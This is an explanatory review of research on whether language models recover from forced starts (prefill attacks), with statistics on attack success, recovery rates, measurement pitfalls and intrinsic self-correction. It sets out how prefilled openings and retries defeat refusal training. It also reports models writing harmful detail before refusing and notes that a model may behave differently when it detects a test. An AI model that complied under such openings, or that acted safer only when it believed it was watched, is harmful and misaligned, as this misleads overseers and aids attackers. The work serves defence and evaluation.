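# Mid-generation self-correction as a safety mechanism under adversarial control

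## What is a forced start, and what would self-correction have to do?

Mid-generation self-correction is a change of course that a language model makes partway through an output, with no new message from outside. It matters for safety because someone else can sometimes write the first words of the model's output. Those supplied words are called a forced start, or prefill. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage at which a model reads its prompt.) If the forced start agrees to a dangerous request, a model that would normally refuse has to continue from that agreement. Forced starts also have harmless uses, such as setting the format of an answer, and a provider can disallow them.

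A model has recovered if it abandons the unsafe opening and ends on a safe answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this ability "deep" safety alignment and argues that the models of the time mostly lacked it.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the request and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, that token joins the text, and the next step begins. With $x$ for the request and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is

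$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the output tokens before position $t$. A forced start fixes the first $k$ tokens and lets the model generate from there:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, y_{\le k}).$$

The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so a token an attacker typed conditions the rest of the output just as one the model generated would. An ordinary model can only append text, so it can correct itself only by writing something that rejects the earlier text, which remains in place.

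A base model, trained only to predict text, will often comply with a harmful request. Developers then teach it to refuse by training it on examples of refusals and rewarding it for responses that human raters prefer. The resulting refusals tend to start the same way. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model, began its responses to a set of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Refusal training acts mostly on these first words, which a forced start replaces.

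Suppose a library runs a chatbot with instructions not to give away the endings of novels, and a reader asks who the murderer is. The model would normally begin with something like "I'd rather not spoil it", because training has put most of the probability on openings like that. If someone forces the response to begin with "Of course! The murderer turns out to be", then in almost any text a name comes next. The model can still refuse, but to turn back it has to break off in a way few writers would at that point, such as "...turns out to be, well, actually, you're only on chapter three, so I'll leave that for you to find out." The hard part is producing the first unlikely word or two, since the rest of the refusal follows easily after "actually".

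Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency to carry on "autoregressive consistency". In their idealised definition, the probability of the next token in a given response approaches 1 as the response gets longer. To test how well real models fit this definition, they measured the probability that two base models gave to each successive token in a refusing and a harmful response to each of 256 harmful instructions. For both kinds of response, the probability rose steeply after the first few positions, then levelled off well below 1. They accept that the data support only a soft version of the definition.

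A forced start can also make a model safer. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama-2-7B base model to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the model had no refusal training. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a similar effect in two small models that reason before they answer. A safety-related opening of a single token cut harmful responses from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the other. Longer safety openings did no better on the whole. So refusal after a safe opening does not show that a model can resist a harmful one.

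The model probably becomes less likely to break off as compliant text accumulates, because of autoregressive consistency. If so, a break is most likely in the first few sentences after the forced ones, and a long output helps less than it would if the chance stayed constant. At a constant 1% per sentence, a fifty-sentence answer would contain at least one break about 40% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.40$.

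### The reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text, before the final answer. With $z$ for the trace and $y$ now for the answer alone, generation has two stages:

$$P(z, y \mid x) = \prod_{i} P(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \cdot P(y \mid x, z).$$

A reasoning model's final answer depends on its trace, so a forced start in the trace can affect the answer without forcing any of the answer's own text. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's output into the forced part of the trace, the part the model writes after it, and the final response. The model can correct itself in either of the last two. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction within the trace, which already contains the start of a plan for a harmful answer. The model then flags the plan as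 unsafe, reconsiders the request with safety in mind, and gives a final answer that declines or offers something harmless.

That seems to give a reasoning model more room to correct itself than an ordinary one, though the model may not use much of that room. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut the traces of four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) at various points and sampled eight outcomes from each cut. After only the first fifth of the trace, the eight outcomes were nearly always all refusals or all compliant. The models wrote these traces themselves, with nothing forced, so the result measures how firmly they keep to an early decision, not whether they can recover from a forced start. Still, if late changes are this rare, a mechanism that depends on them has little to build on.

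### Three things called self-correction

Researchers use "self-correction" for procedures that differ in what starts the correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), defines the term broadly as using language models to refine a response while the system is running, with or without tools.

Much of that work concerns review after the model has finished an answer. In a new round, the model receives its own answer with a request to criticize it and then improve it. This counts as intrinsic self-correction if the new round adds no information about whether the answer was wrong. Even then, the model has a new instruction and a point at which it is expected to find fault, and it has neither in the middle of a forced start.

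In mid-generation self-correction, a model changes course within one output. The nearest category in Kamoi and colleagues' survey is "generation-time" correction, which revises intermediate steps while the model is still producing its answer. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier survey, has the same category, alongside post-hoc correction and correction through training. In both surveys, generation-time correction includes feedback from separate critics and tools. Mid-generation self-correction is narrower because the same model generates both the objection and the change of direction as further tokens.

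Some models correct course only after an outside signal. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that inserting a short safety phrase early in the reasoning is often enough to put a model back on a safe path, and that later steps tend to stay there. The model writes the safe continuation, but the interruption comes from outside. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) is a borderline case. Partway through an answer, the defender inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts to refuse. The marker doesn't indicate whether the text is harmful, so the judgement seems to be the model's own, even though the defender triggers it. Both results suggest that a model can often still refuse after a bad start. Neither shows how often it would do so unprompted, and both need a defender who controls the generation process, so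 an attacker running the model on private hardware would simply leave the insertion out.

### How much the attacker controls

An attacker can write part of a model's output in very different situations, and a defence that works in one may have no effect in another.

| What the attacker controls | What the model still writes |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | The whole trace and the whole answer |
| The opening of the answer | The rest of the answer |
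| Part of the trace | The rest of the trace, then the answer |
| The whole trace | The answer only |
| Repeated intervention during generation | The stretches between interventions |
| The weights | Everything, but as an altered model |

If the attacker controls only the prompt, the model itself writes any unsafe start, even if the prompt was designed to cause it. If the attacker writes the whole reasoning trace, the model cannot correct itself within the trace, so its answer has to contradict reasoning it did not produce. If the attacker can intervene repeatedly, the model has to keep correcting itself, because an attacker who sees it recover can push it off course again. Peng and colleagues test partial traces, whole traces and repeated resets.

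Control of the weights is a different threat because the attacker can train the model to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues report that very brief fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. There is no reason to expect trained self-correction to be exempt from this. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has every kind of control in the table, while the user of a hosted service has only what the provider allows.

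### Measuring recovery

Studies often report a safety score, which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, rates safe. They also often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a response that meets the study's definition of harmful. When researchers judge one response per request as either safe or unsafe, the two rates add up to 100%.

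The recovery rate has a different denominator. Zhang and colleagues count only the cases in which a monitoring model has flagged the trace as unsafe, and measure how many of those still end in a safe answer. A model with a higher recovery rate can therefore be less safe overall if it drifts into unsafe reasoning more often. Suppose two hypothetical models each receive 100 harmful requests, and every trace without a flag ends safely. The first model drifts into unsafe reasoning 10 times and recovers 5 times, so its recovery rate is 50% and its safety score is 95%. The second drifts 60 times and recovers 48 times, so its recovery rate is 80% but its safety score is only 88%. When the experimenter forces an unsafe start on every request, the safety score of the final answers equals the recovery rate.

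Figures from different studies are rarely comparable, even when they share a name. One reason is that studies may judge different parts of the output. A reasoning model may spell out something dangerous in its trace and then decline in its answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, therefore count harm in the answer alone separately from harm in either the trace or the answer. They also report how many outputs contained an answer at all, since a missing answer is not a refusal. Results also depend on whether reasoning is switched on. In one small Qwen3 model, switching it on without changing the weights raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%.

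An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the number of attempts than on anything else. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score in effect counted a success if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the second used only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The requests also vary in quality. Of ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activity in another study, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke the relevant policy.

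Judges make mistakes as well, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true attack success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher even though the systems are equally safe.

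Real judges can be worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with several thousand human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only outputs that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leans towards hard cases and the result does not represent the error rate of a typical evaluation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found a less serious problem. Its judges agreed only moderately with one another and split on a substantial fraction of individual responses.

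Comparisons within one study that use the same requests and the same judge before and after a change are safer than comparisons across studies, but they can still mislead. An output that recovers from a forced start is awkward to grade because it contains both a harmful opening and a refusal, and the verdict may depend on whether the judge is shown the forced words.

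## How often do reasoning models turn back after a forced start?

How often a reasoning model turns back depends mostly on the model. After the same kind of forced opening, one commercial reasoning model complied fully with about 1% of harmful requests and another with 78%. The researchers tested the models as released, with no extra training in recovery, but only the companies know what training the commercial models had already had.

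### A forced start in the answer

Brūna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, sent the same 100 harmful requests to three reasoning models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Without a forced start, DeepSeek and Claude refused every request and Gemini answered only one. The researchers then forced the answer to open with either a generic expression of willingness, identical for every request, or a restatement of the particular request. A judge model was given only the text after the forced words and classified it as full compliance, partial compliance (more than one sentence of harmful content before the model broke off) or no harmful content.

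| Model | Generic opening: full | Generic opening: partial | Request-specific opening: full | Request-specific opening: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78% | 1% | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19% | 22% | 56% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Haiku 4.5 provides the strongest evidence for trusting a model to turn back. It dropped 97 of the 100 generic openings and 98 of the request-specific ones before writing anything that the judge counted as harmful. With a sample of 100, however, one failure would still be compatible with a true compliance rate of around 5%. The requests and the specific openings also come from AdvBench, a public collection that dates from 2023, so any developer could have trained on them. Anthropic lists susceptibility to forced starts among the things it evaluates, as Brūna and colleagues point out, so it has probably also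 worked on reducing it. Haiku therefore shows that a commercial model can resist these openings, but not that ordinary safety training is enough to produce that resistance.

DeepSeek V4 Flash provides more evidence about self-correction partway through an answer, because the judge often found it reversing course. After the generic opening, it produced nothing harmful for 59 requests, complied fully with 19, and started to comply with the other 22 before stopping. In one case of partial compliance that Brūna and colleagues print, the model begins a tutorial on counterfeit goods, starts listing materials, and then stops and calls the whole thing a terrible idea.

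With the request-specific opening, partial compliance fell from 22 cases to 2 and harmless outputs fell from 59 to 42, while full compliance almost tripled to 56. Perhaps an opening that states the topic and format leaves the model no natural place to stop, as Lyu and colleagues' idea of autoregressive consistency would predict. But the judge's instructions also count an output as full compliance if the model refused only after giving enough harmful detail, so the 56 may include some late refusals.

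Brūna and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's partial cases come from its reasoning trace, which sometimes steers the response back to safety. The evidence for this is thin because they compare DeepSeek with Gemini, and the two models differ in far more than how they reason. A forced answer also begins after the point where the trace would normally end, so the model may have no trace in which to reconsider. In the counterfeiting example, the model changes course in the answer itself.

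DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the tested models, graded its own outputs and those of its competitors. When a researcher graded 100 outputs by hand, the two sets of grades matched exactly in 92% of cases and rarely differed by more than one step. Errors on that scale can't explain the gap between 1% and 78%, but they could easily explain the difference between Gemini's 78% and 83%. The providers also run different safety measures around their models, so the results partly reflect those measures as well as the models themselves.

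Open-weight models have done worse against a more persistent attacker. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of forced start, each in five versions, on 179 requests that mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Across six recent models, a generic expression of willingness produced a harmful response for 19.6% of requests on average, and a request-specific one for 47.1%. Request-specific starts also worked better on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the percentages are not comparable because Struppek and colleagues counted a success if two judge models both rated the response to any of the five versions as strongly helpful to the attacker.

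Other kinds of opening worked better. For five of the six models, the most effective single kind succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. An attacker who tried all 115 openings could get a harmful response to almost every request from almost every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six, still produced one for 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

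Some of the harmful responses may come from repeated attempts rather than the forced start. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with no forced start, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most consistently in that test, but the most effective single kind of forced start worked on more than 90% of requests to it, so in that model the forced start was clearly the cause.

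Struppek and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so they did not test this kind of attack on Haiku 4.5. If each opening had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 115 of them would succeed at least once on about 69% of requests. Failures probably cluster on a few requests, which would lower that figure. Even so, a 1% failure rate on a single attempt gives little assurance against an attacker who can retry freely.

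### A forced start in the reasoning

Models might recover more often when the forced text is in the reasoning trace. Peng and colleagues tested this before they introduced their own training method. They used five models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. GPT-4o judged the final answers to 313 harmful requests. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest safety score, 14.0%. The researchers took the first 200 words of its reasoning on each request and made the other four models continue from there.

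The average safety score of those four fell from 58.4% to 37.1%, a relative drop of 36.4%. The score of the 32-billion-parameter model, which had been the safest of the five, fell the most, from 72.2% to 35.1%. Restarting from a fixed text doesn't seem to lower safety much by itself, since the smallest model's score moved by less than a point when it continued from its own 200 words.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, a 2025 paper, also measures recovery by comparing performance with and without an injected thought. A model that always recovered would lose no performance, but the size of the loss is not a recovery rate. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the loss is easy to misread because a weak model wrote the 200 words, which were not designed as an attack, and some of them lead to a refusal.

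Their figures do allow a lower bound on the recovery rate. Let $b$ be the share of requests on which the smallest model ends safely from its own opening, which is 13.3%, and let $s$ be another model's safety score from the same openings. At most $b$ of that score can come from openings that ended well for the smallest model too. The rest must come from openings that led the smallest model to a harmful answer, so the other model turned back from at least

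$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of those bad openings. That works out at about 9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 25% for the 32-billion one, 37% for the 8-billion one and 40% for the 14-billion one. The true rates could be some way higher, but four models that each turned back from most bad openings would have scored better than these did.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model with a different training recipe, did much better. Its safety score fell from 95.2% to 76.7%, so by the same formula it turned back from at least 73% of the bad openings. That is a respectable rate for a model of its size with no special training, but the model still gave unsafe answers to almost a quarter of the requests.

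The researchers also ran the experiment in the other direction, giving the other four DeepSeek models the first 200 words from the safest of the five, and reported that the four became 91.7% safer on average. This figure is the average of their relative changes, which were roughly +265%, +77%, +23% and +2%. The largest was for the smallest model, whose score rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. The average score rose from 43.9% to 63.8%, a relative gain of 45%. (For the 36.4% drop, the two ways of averaging give nearly the same result.) The safer opening helped the weakest models a great deal but did almost nothing for the 14-billion-parameter one.

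Qwen3-4B became less safe even with the safer model's text, falling from 95.2% to 84.4%. The most likely explanation is that the safer model's openings were still worse than the ones Qwen3-4B would have written, since that model scored only 72.2% on its own. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that any unfamiliar text disrupts a well-aligned model.

Models also pick up excessive caution from reasoning they are made to continue. On a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, the 32-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from 97.2 to 88.0 when it continued from Qwen3-4B's more cautious reasoning, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 84.0 to 93.2 when it continued from the larger model's. Peng and colleagues saw a milder effect in mathematics, where the weak model's opening lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by seven points. The weak model solves 78% of those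 problems on its own, so most of its openings were presumably sound. In all three settings, the models' performance tended to move towards the quality of the reasoning they were given. That fits Ri and colleagues' finding that traces rarely change course late, even without interference.

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B is an exception. When Struppek and colleagues forced the start of its reasoning trace, it produced a harmful response for only 25% of requests, even counting every opening they tried. It usually wrote a short explanation of why it could not allow the request and then refused. When they instead forced the start of the answer and the model had done no reasoning, it produced a harmful response for at least 99% of requests. The weights and requests were the same in both conditions, so much of this model's resistance seems to depend on the reasoning it writes for itself. This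 is better evidence that a model can recover during its trace than the comparison between DeepSeek and Gemini. It also means that the model loses this protection when it skips the reasoning, and Struppek and colleagues found that openings tailored to the model could defeat the protection as well.

### Turning back too late

Many of the other models in that study eventually refused. When Struppek and colleagues forced the start of the trace in DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, a successful attack typically put nearly all of the harmful content in the trace, even though the final answer often declined the request. They read a number of these traces and found the harmful material well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or working code, so they counted these outputs as successful attacks. They did not check whether the instructions were correct, since that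 would take sensitive expertise.

Zhang and colleagues would score the same output as a recovery, and Peng and colleagues would score it as safe, because both base their scores on the final answer. The lower bounds above therefore include any case in which a model wrote something dangerous in its trace and then declined.

The right count depends on who can read the trace. If a hosted service hides the trace and the final answer is a refusal, the person asking gains nothing. But anyone running an open-weight model can read everything it writes, and is also best placed to force the start of a trace. A refusal after the harmful details gives very little protection against that attacker, so Struppek and colleagues' way of counting is sensible there. Zhang and colleagues' measure makes more sense when a model begins unsafe reasoning without being forced, on a service that keeps the trace private.

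The same problem arises inside an answer. Suppose someone forces the library chatbot from the previous section to start a 20-sentence summary of a novel's ending, and the third sentence names the murderer. Suppose too that the chatbot has a 5% chance at each sentence of breaking off instead of writing it. The chance that it breaks off somewhere in the summary is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

so a judge who looks only at how the output ends will report a recovery rate of 64%. The chance that it breaks off before giving the name is

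$$1 - 0.95^{3} \approx 0.14.$$

The chatbot reveals who did it in 86% of outputs. In half of all outputs, it gives the name and then turns back. To withhold the name 95% of the time, it would need about a 63% chance of stopping at each sentence.

A murderer's name is an extreme case because a single word reveals the whole answer. Instructions that stop before the last steps may be useless, so a refusal at sentence fifteen could prevent most of the harm. The label "partial compliance" covers both cases. For DeepSeek V4 Flash with a generic opening, the attack success rate is 19% if partial answers are counted as harmless and 41% if they are counted as being as harmful as full ones.

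The example also assumes a constant chance of breaking off. If the chance falls as the output goes on, fewer of the recoveries come too late. Direct evidence on timing is scarce. Peng and colleagues recorded where a model they had trained to recover first began to question its reasoning after a forced start. Only 31% of these moments fell in the first quarter of the trace the model then wrote, and 12% fell in the last quarter. These positions are relative to the length of the trace, so they don't show how much harmful detail came before the change of course. But they suggest that late recovery is common even in a model that recovers well, which matters unless the system can also discard the text already written.

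A model that fails to turn back may still give a worse answer than it could have. Struppek and colleagues compared harmful responses obtained through forced starts with responses from copies of the same models whose weights had been altered to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 rated the responses for clarity, completeness and depth. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it judged the altered copies' responses better in 86% and 92% of cases, so the original models' tendency to refuse may still have made their responses vaguer. But for GPT-OSS-120B, it judged the forced-start response better in 87% of cases. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and altering the weights can itself make a model less capable.

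### What developers report

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was more robust to misuse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and better on most other alignment measures, but slightly worse at resisting forced starts. Evidently, robustness to misuse can improve while resistance to forced starts declines, as one would expect if safety training acts mostly on the first words of a response. Developers therefore can't infer one from the other and have to test both.

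Such tests may overstate how well the model resists forced starts. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but if a model is more careful when it detects a test, its measured resistance will be too high, whether the developer or outside researchers run the test.

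Brūna and colleagues note that some later Claude models reject forced starts in the answer, and that OpenAI's interfaces ignore them. This protects users of those services whether or not the model would have turned back. It also prevents outside researchers from testing whether those models recover, so the evidence will have to come mainly from the companies.

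## Can models correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback?

Language models can sometimes correct their own reasoning, mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check, and usually after being prompted to look again. They rarely catch the mistakes they make naturally. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where every problem has a known answer and researchers don't need a judge to decide what is harmful.

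### Asking for a second look

Several early studies reported large gains from asking a model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop. In their tests, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review available, for up to two rounds. In the version that earlier studies had used, the experimenters checked each answer and stopped as soon as the model was right, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues then removed this check and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

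The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two rounds, unguided | When experimenters stop at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
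| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases with outside feedback and fell in all six without it. Some drops were tiny (HotpotQA had only 100 questions, so one point is one question), but others were not. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

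Random guessing would produce most of even the biggest gain in the last column. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and the model is asked to try again only after a wrong answer, so the request itself reveals the error. Ruling out each rejected option and guessing among the rest would find the right one within two more tries half the time. Starting from 75.8%, that would raise accuracy to $75.8 + 0.5 \times 24.2 = 87.9\%$, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

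Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. A good model has especially little room for that kind of mistake. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer and $d$ the chance that it spoils a right one, the review helps only when

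$$(1-a)\,c > a\,d.$$

GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy on GSM8K, so a review would have raised its accuracy only if it was more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Safety has the same trade-off, because a model that abandons its answers too readily will also abandon harmless ones (over-refusal).

Two more comparisons in the paper make the early gains look even weaker. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, they got 83.0% right using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%. In a writing task where the model had to use a long list of concepts, review had raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the original prompt hadn't clearly told the model to use *all* the concepts. Once Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first draft covered 81.8%, and review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

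Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature up to May 2024. They found no major study in which a model, prompted to criticize its own work, improved on its best first attempt at general tasks under fair conditions. They also considered the comparisons in studies of toxic text unfair, because the first prompt often had not asked for a harmless response. In their analysis, the bottleneck is producing the criticism, since models can usually improve an answer when they have reliable feedback.

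The survey identifies three conditions under which self-correction works. One is reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program. Another is fine-tuning the model to correct itself, though many of the studies that did this used more than 100,000 examples. The last is a task in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, if a model has listed politicians born in New York, it can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single line of arithmetic.

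### Was the prompt to blame?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied that Huang and colleagues had pushed the models into changing their answers, because a request to "find problems" implies that there are some. They also objected to random sampling during the review, because a model that usually decides correctly will sometimes pick the wrong verdict by chance. Liu and colleagues turned the randomness off and compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks.

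GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.1% with the original wording, and to 73.5% with a more balanced wording that still mentioned correct and incorrect answers. With a neutral wording, it rose from 74.8% to 75.9%. Three other models also gained on average with the neutral wording, by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

The wording seems to have caused much of the damage, but even without that damage, review helps very little. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one extra question out of 1,221. Random sampling can't fully explain the damage either, since Huang and colleagues had turned it off for Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and both still did worse after review.

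Some of the benefit of self-review may come from giving the model a chance to do reasoning it skipped the first time, rather than from correcting errors. In one test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer without first explaining its reasoning and then to review the answer, giving reasons before a verdict. Accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%, exactly what the model scored when it explained its reasoning before its first answer.

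The paper reports one much larger gain, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which improved from 73.7% to 85.4% on average. But before the review it had scored below the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so something other than a lack of ability probably lowered its initial score.

### Newer models and easier checks

By June 2026, results were more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, again with no outside feedback. When they pooled results across models, having the models review their own work significantly improved performance on every benchmark.

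By far the most convincing gains came on SAT, a logic problem in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check, one clause at a time. With review, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large. On average, review removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model turned right answers into wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems.

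On harder-to-check questions, a similar-looking gain can hide many right answers that became wrong. Haiku improved from 11.0% to 13.5% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. It corrected its answers on 11.0% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, losing more than three-quarters of the answers it originally had right. Although its score went up, a model like that isn't recognizing its errors in any useful sense.

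Haiku also did slightly worse after review in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue to several target words. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so it was effectively starting again. No other model did this, and Stav and colleagues treat it as a quirk of Haiku on that task.

Stav and colleagues then looked at the sub-tasks of a broad reasoning benchmark, where two other models had rated how easy each answer was to check and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from review was correlated with both ratings (0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning), which fits Kamoi and colleagues' third condition quite well. Unlike models in 2023, current models can make use of an easy check without an outside tool. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the extra computation, because Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote that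 used the same amount of computation.

In all of these studies, though, someone asked the model to look again, and a forced start comes with no such request.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct their own errors without being asked to. It forces the model's reply to start with a mathematical error rather than a harmful opening, and the model has to continue from that wrong answer or faulty reasoning. In the comparison condition, the same text appears in the user's message, and the model writes a fresh reply. If the model corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to correct itself.

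Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}.$$

A value of 0 means that it makes no difference whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own text, and 1 means that the model never corrects the error in its own text. If a model never corrects the user either, Tsui sets the value to 0. On faulty GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own text. Its blind spot was therefore $1 - 0.019/0.652 \approx 97\%$.

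Across 14 non-reasoning models and three sets of problems, the average was 64.5%. The easiest set asked things like which letter comes after A. On those questions, models corrected 91% of wrong answers that appeared in a user's message, but only 50% of those in their own text. Stronger commercial models had the problem too. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of these errors in a user's message and 42.7% in its own answer.

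Some of this gap may arise because inserted text such as "The answer is 3" is already a complete answer, so the model can end its turn. When the error is in the user's message, the model still has a whole reply to write. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation. An attacker's forced start usually breaks off before the harmful part, so the model can't end its turn there as it could after a complete answer.

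When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. On the faulty GSM8K solutions, accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% the models achieved when the error was the user's. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These results strongly support the idea that the hard part of a reversal is producing the first word or two.

But the experimenter supplied the word "Wait" in these tests, so they show that the models could correct themselves after an interruption, but not that they would interrupt themselves. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model drop a right one, as models did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

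Training data is at least part of the reason models don't produce the word themselves. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in five collections made for ordinary chat models, but 170 in a large collection of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families. The experiment records the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. Averaging the differences over many problems gives a "conversational-role direction":

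$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{model}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right).$$

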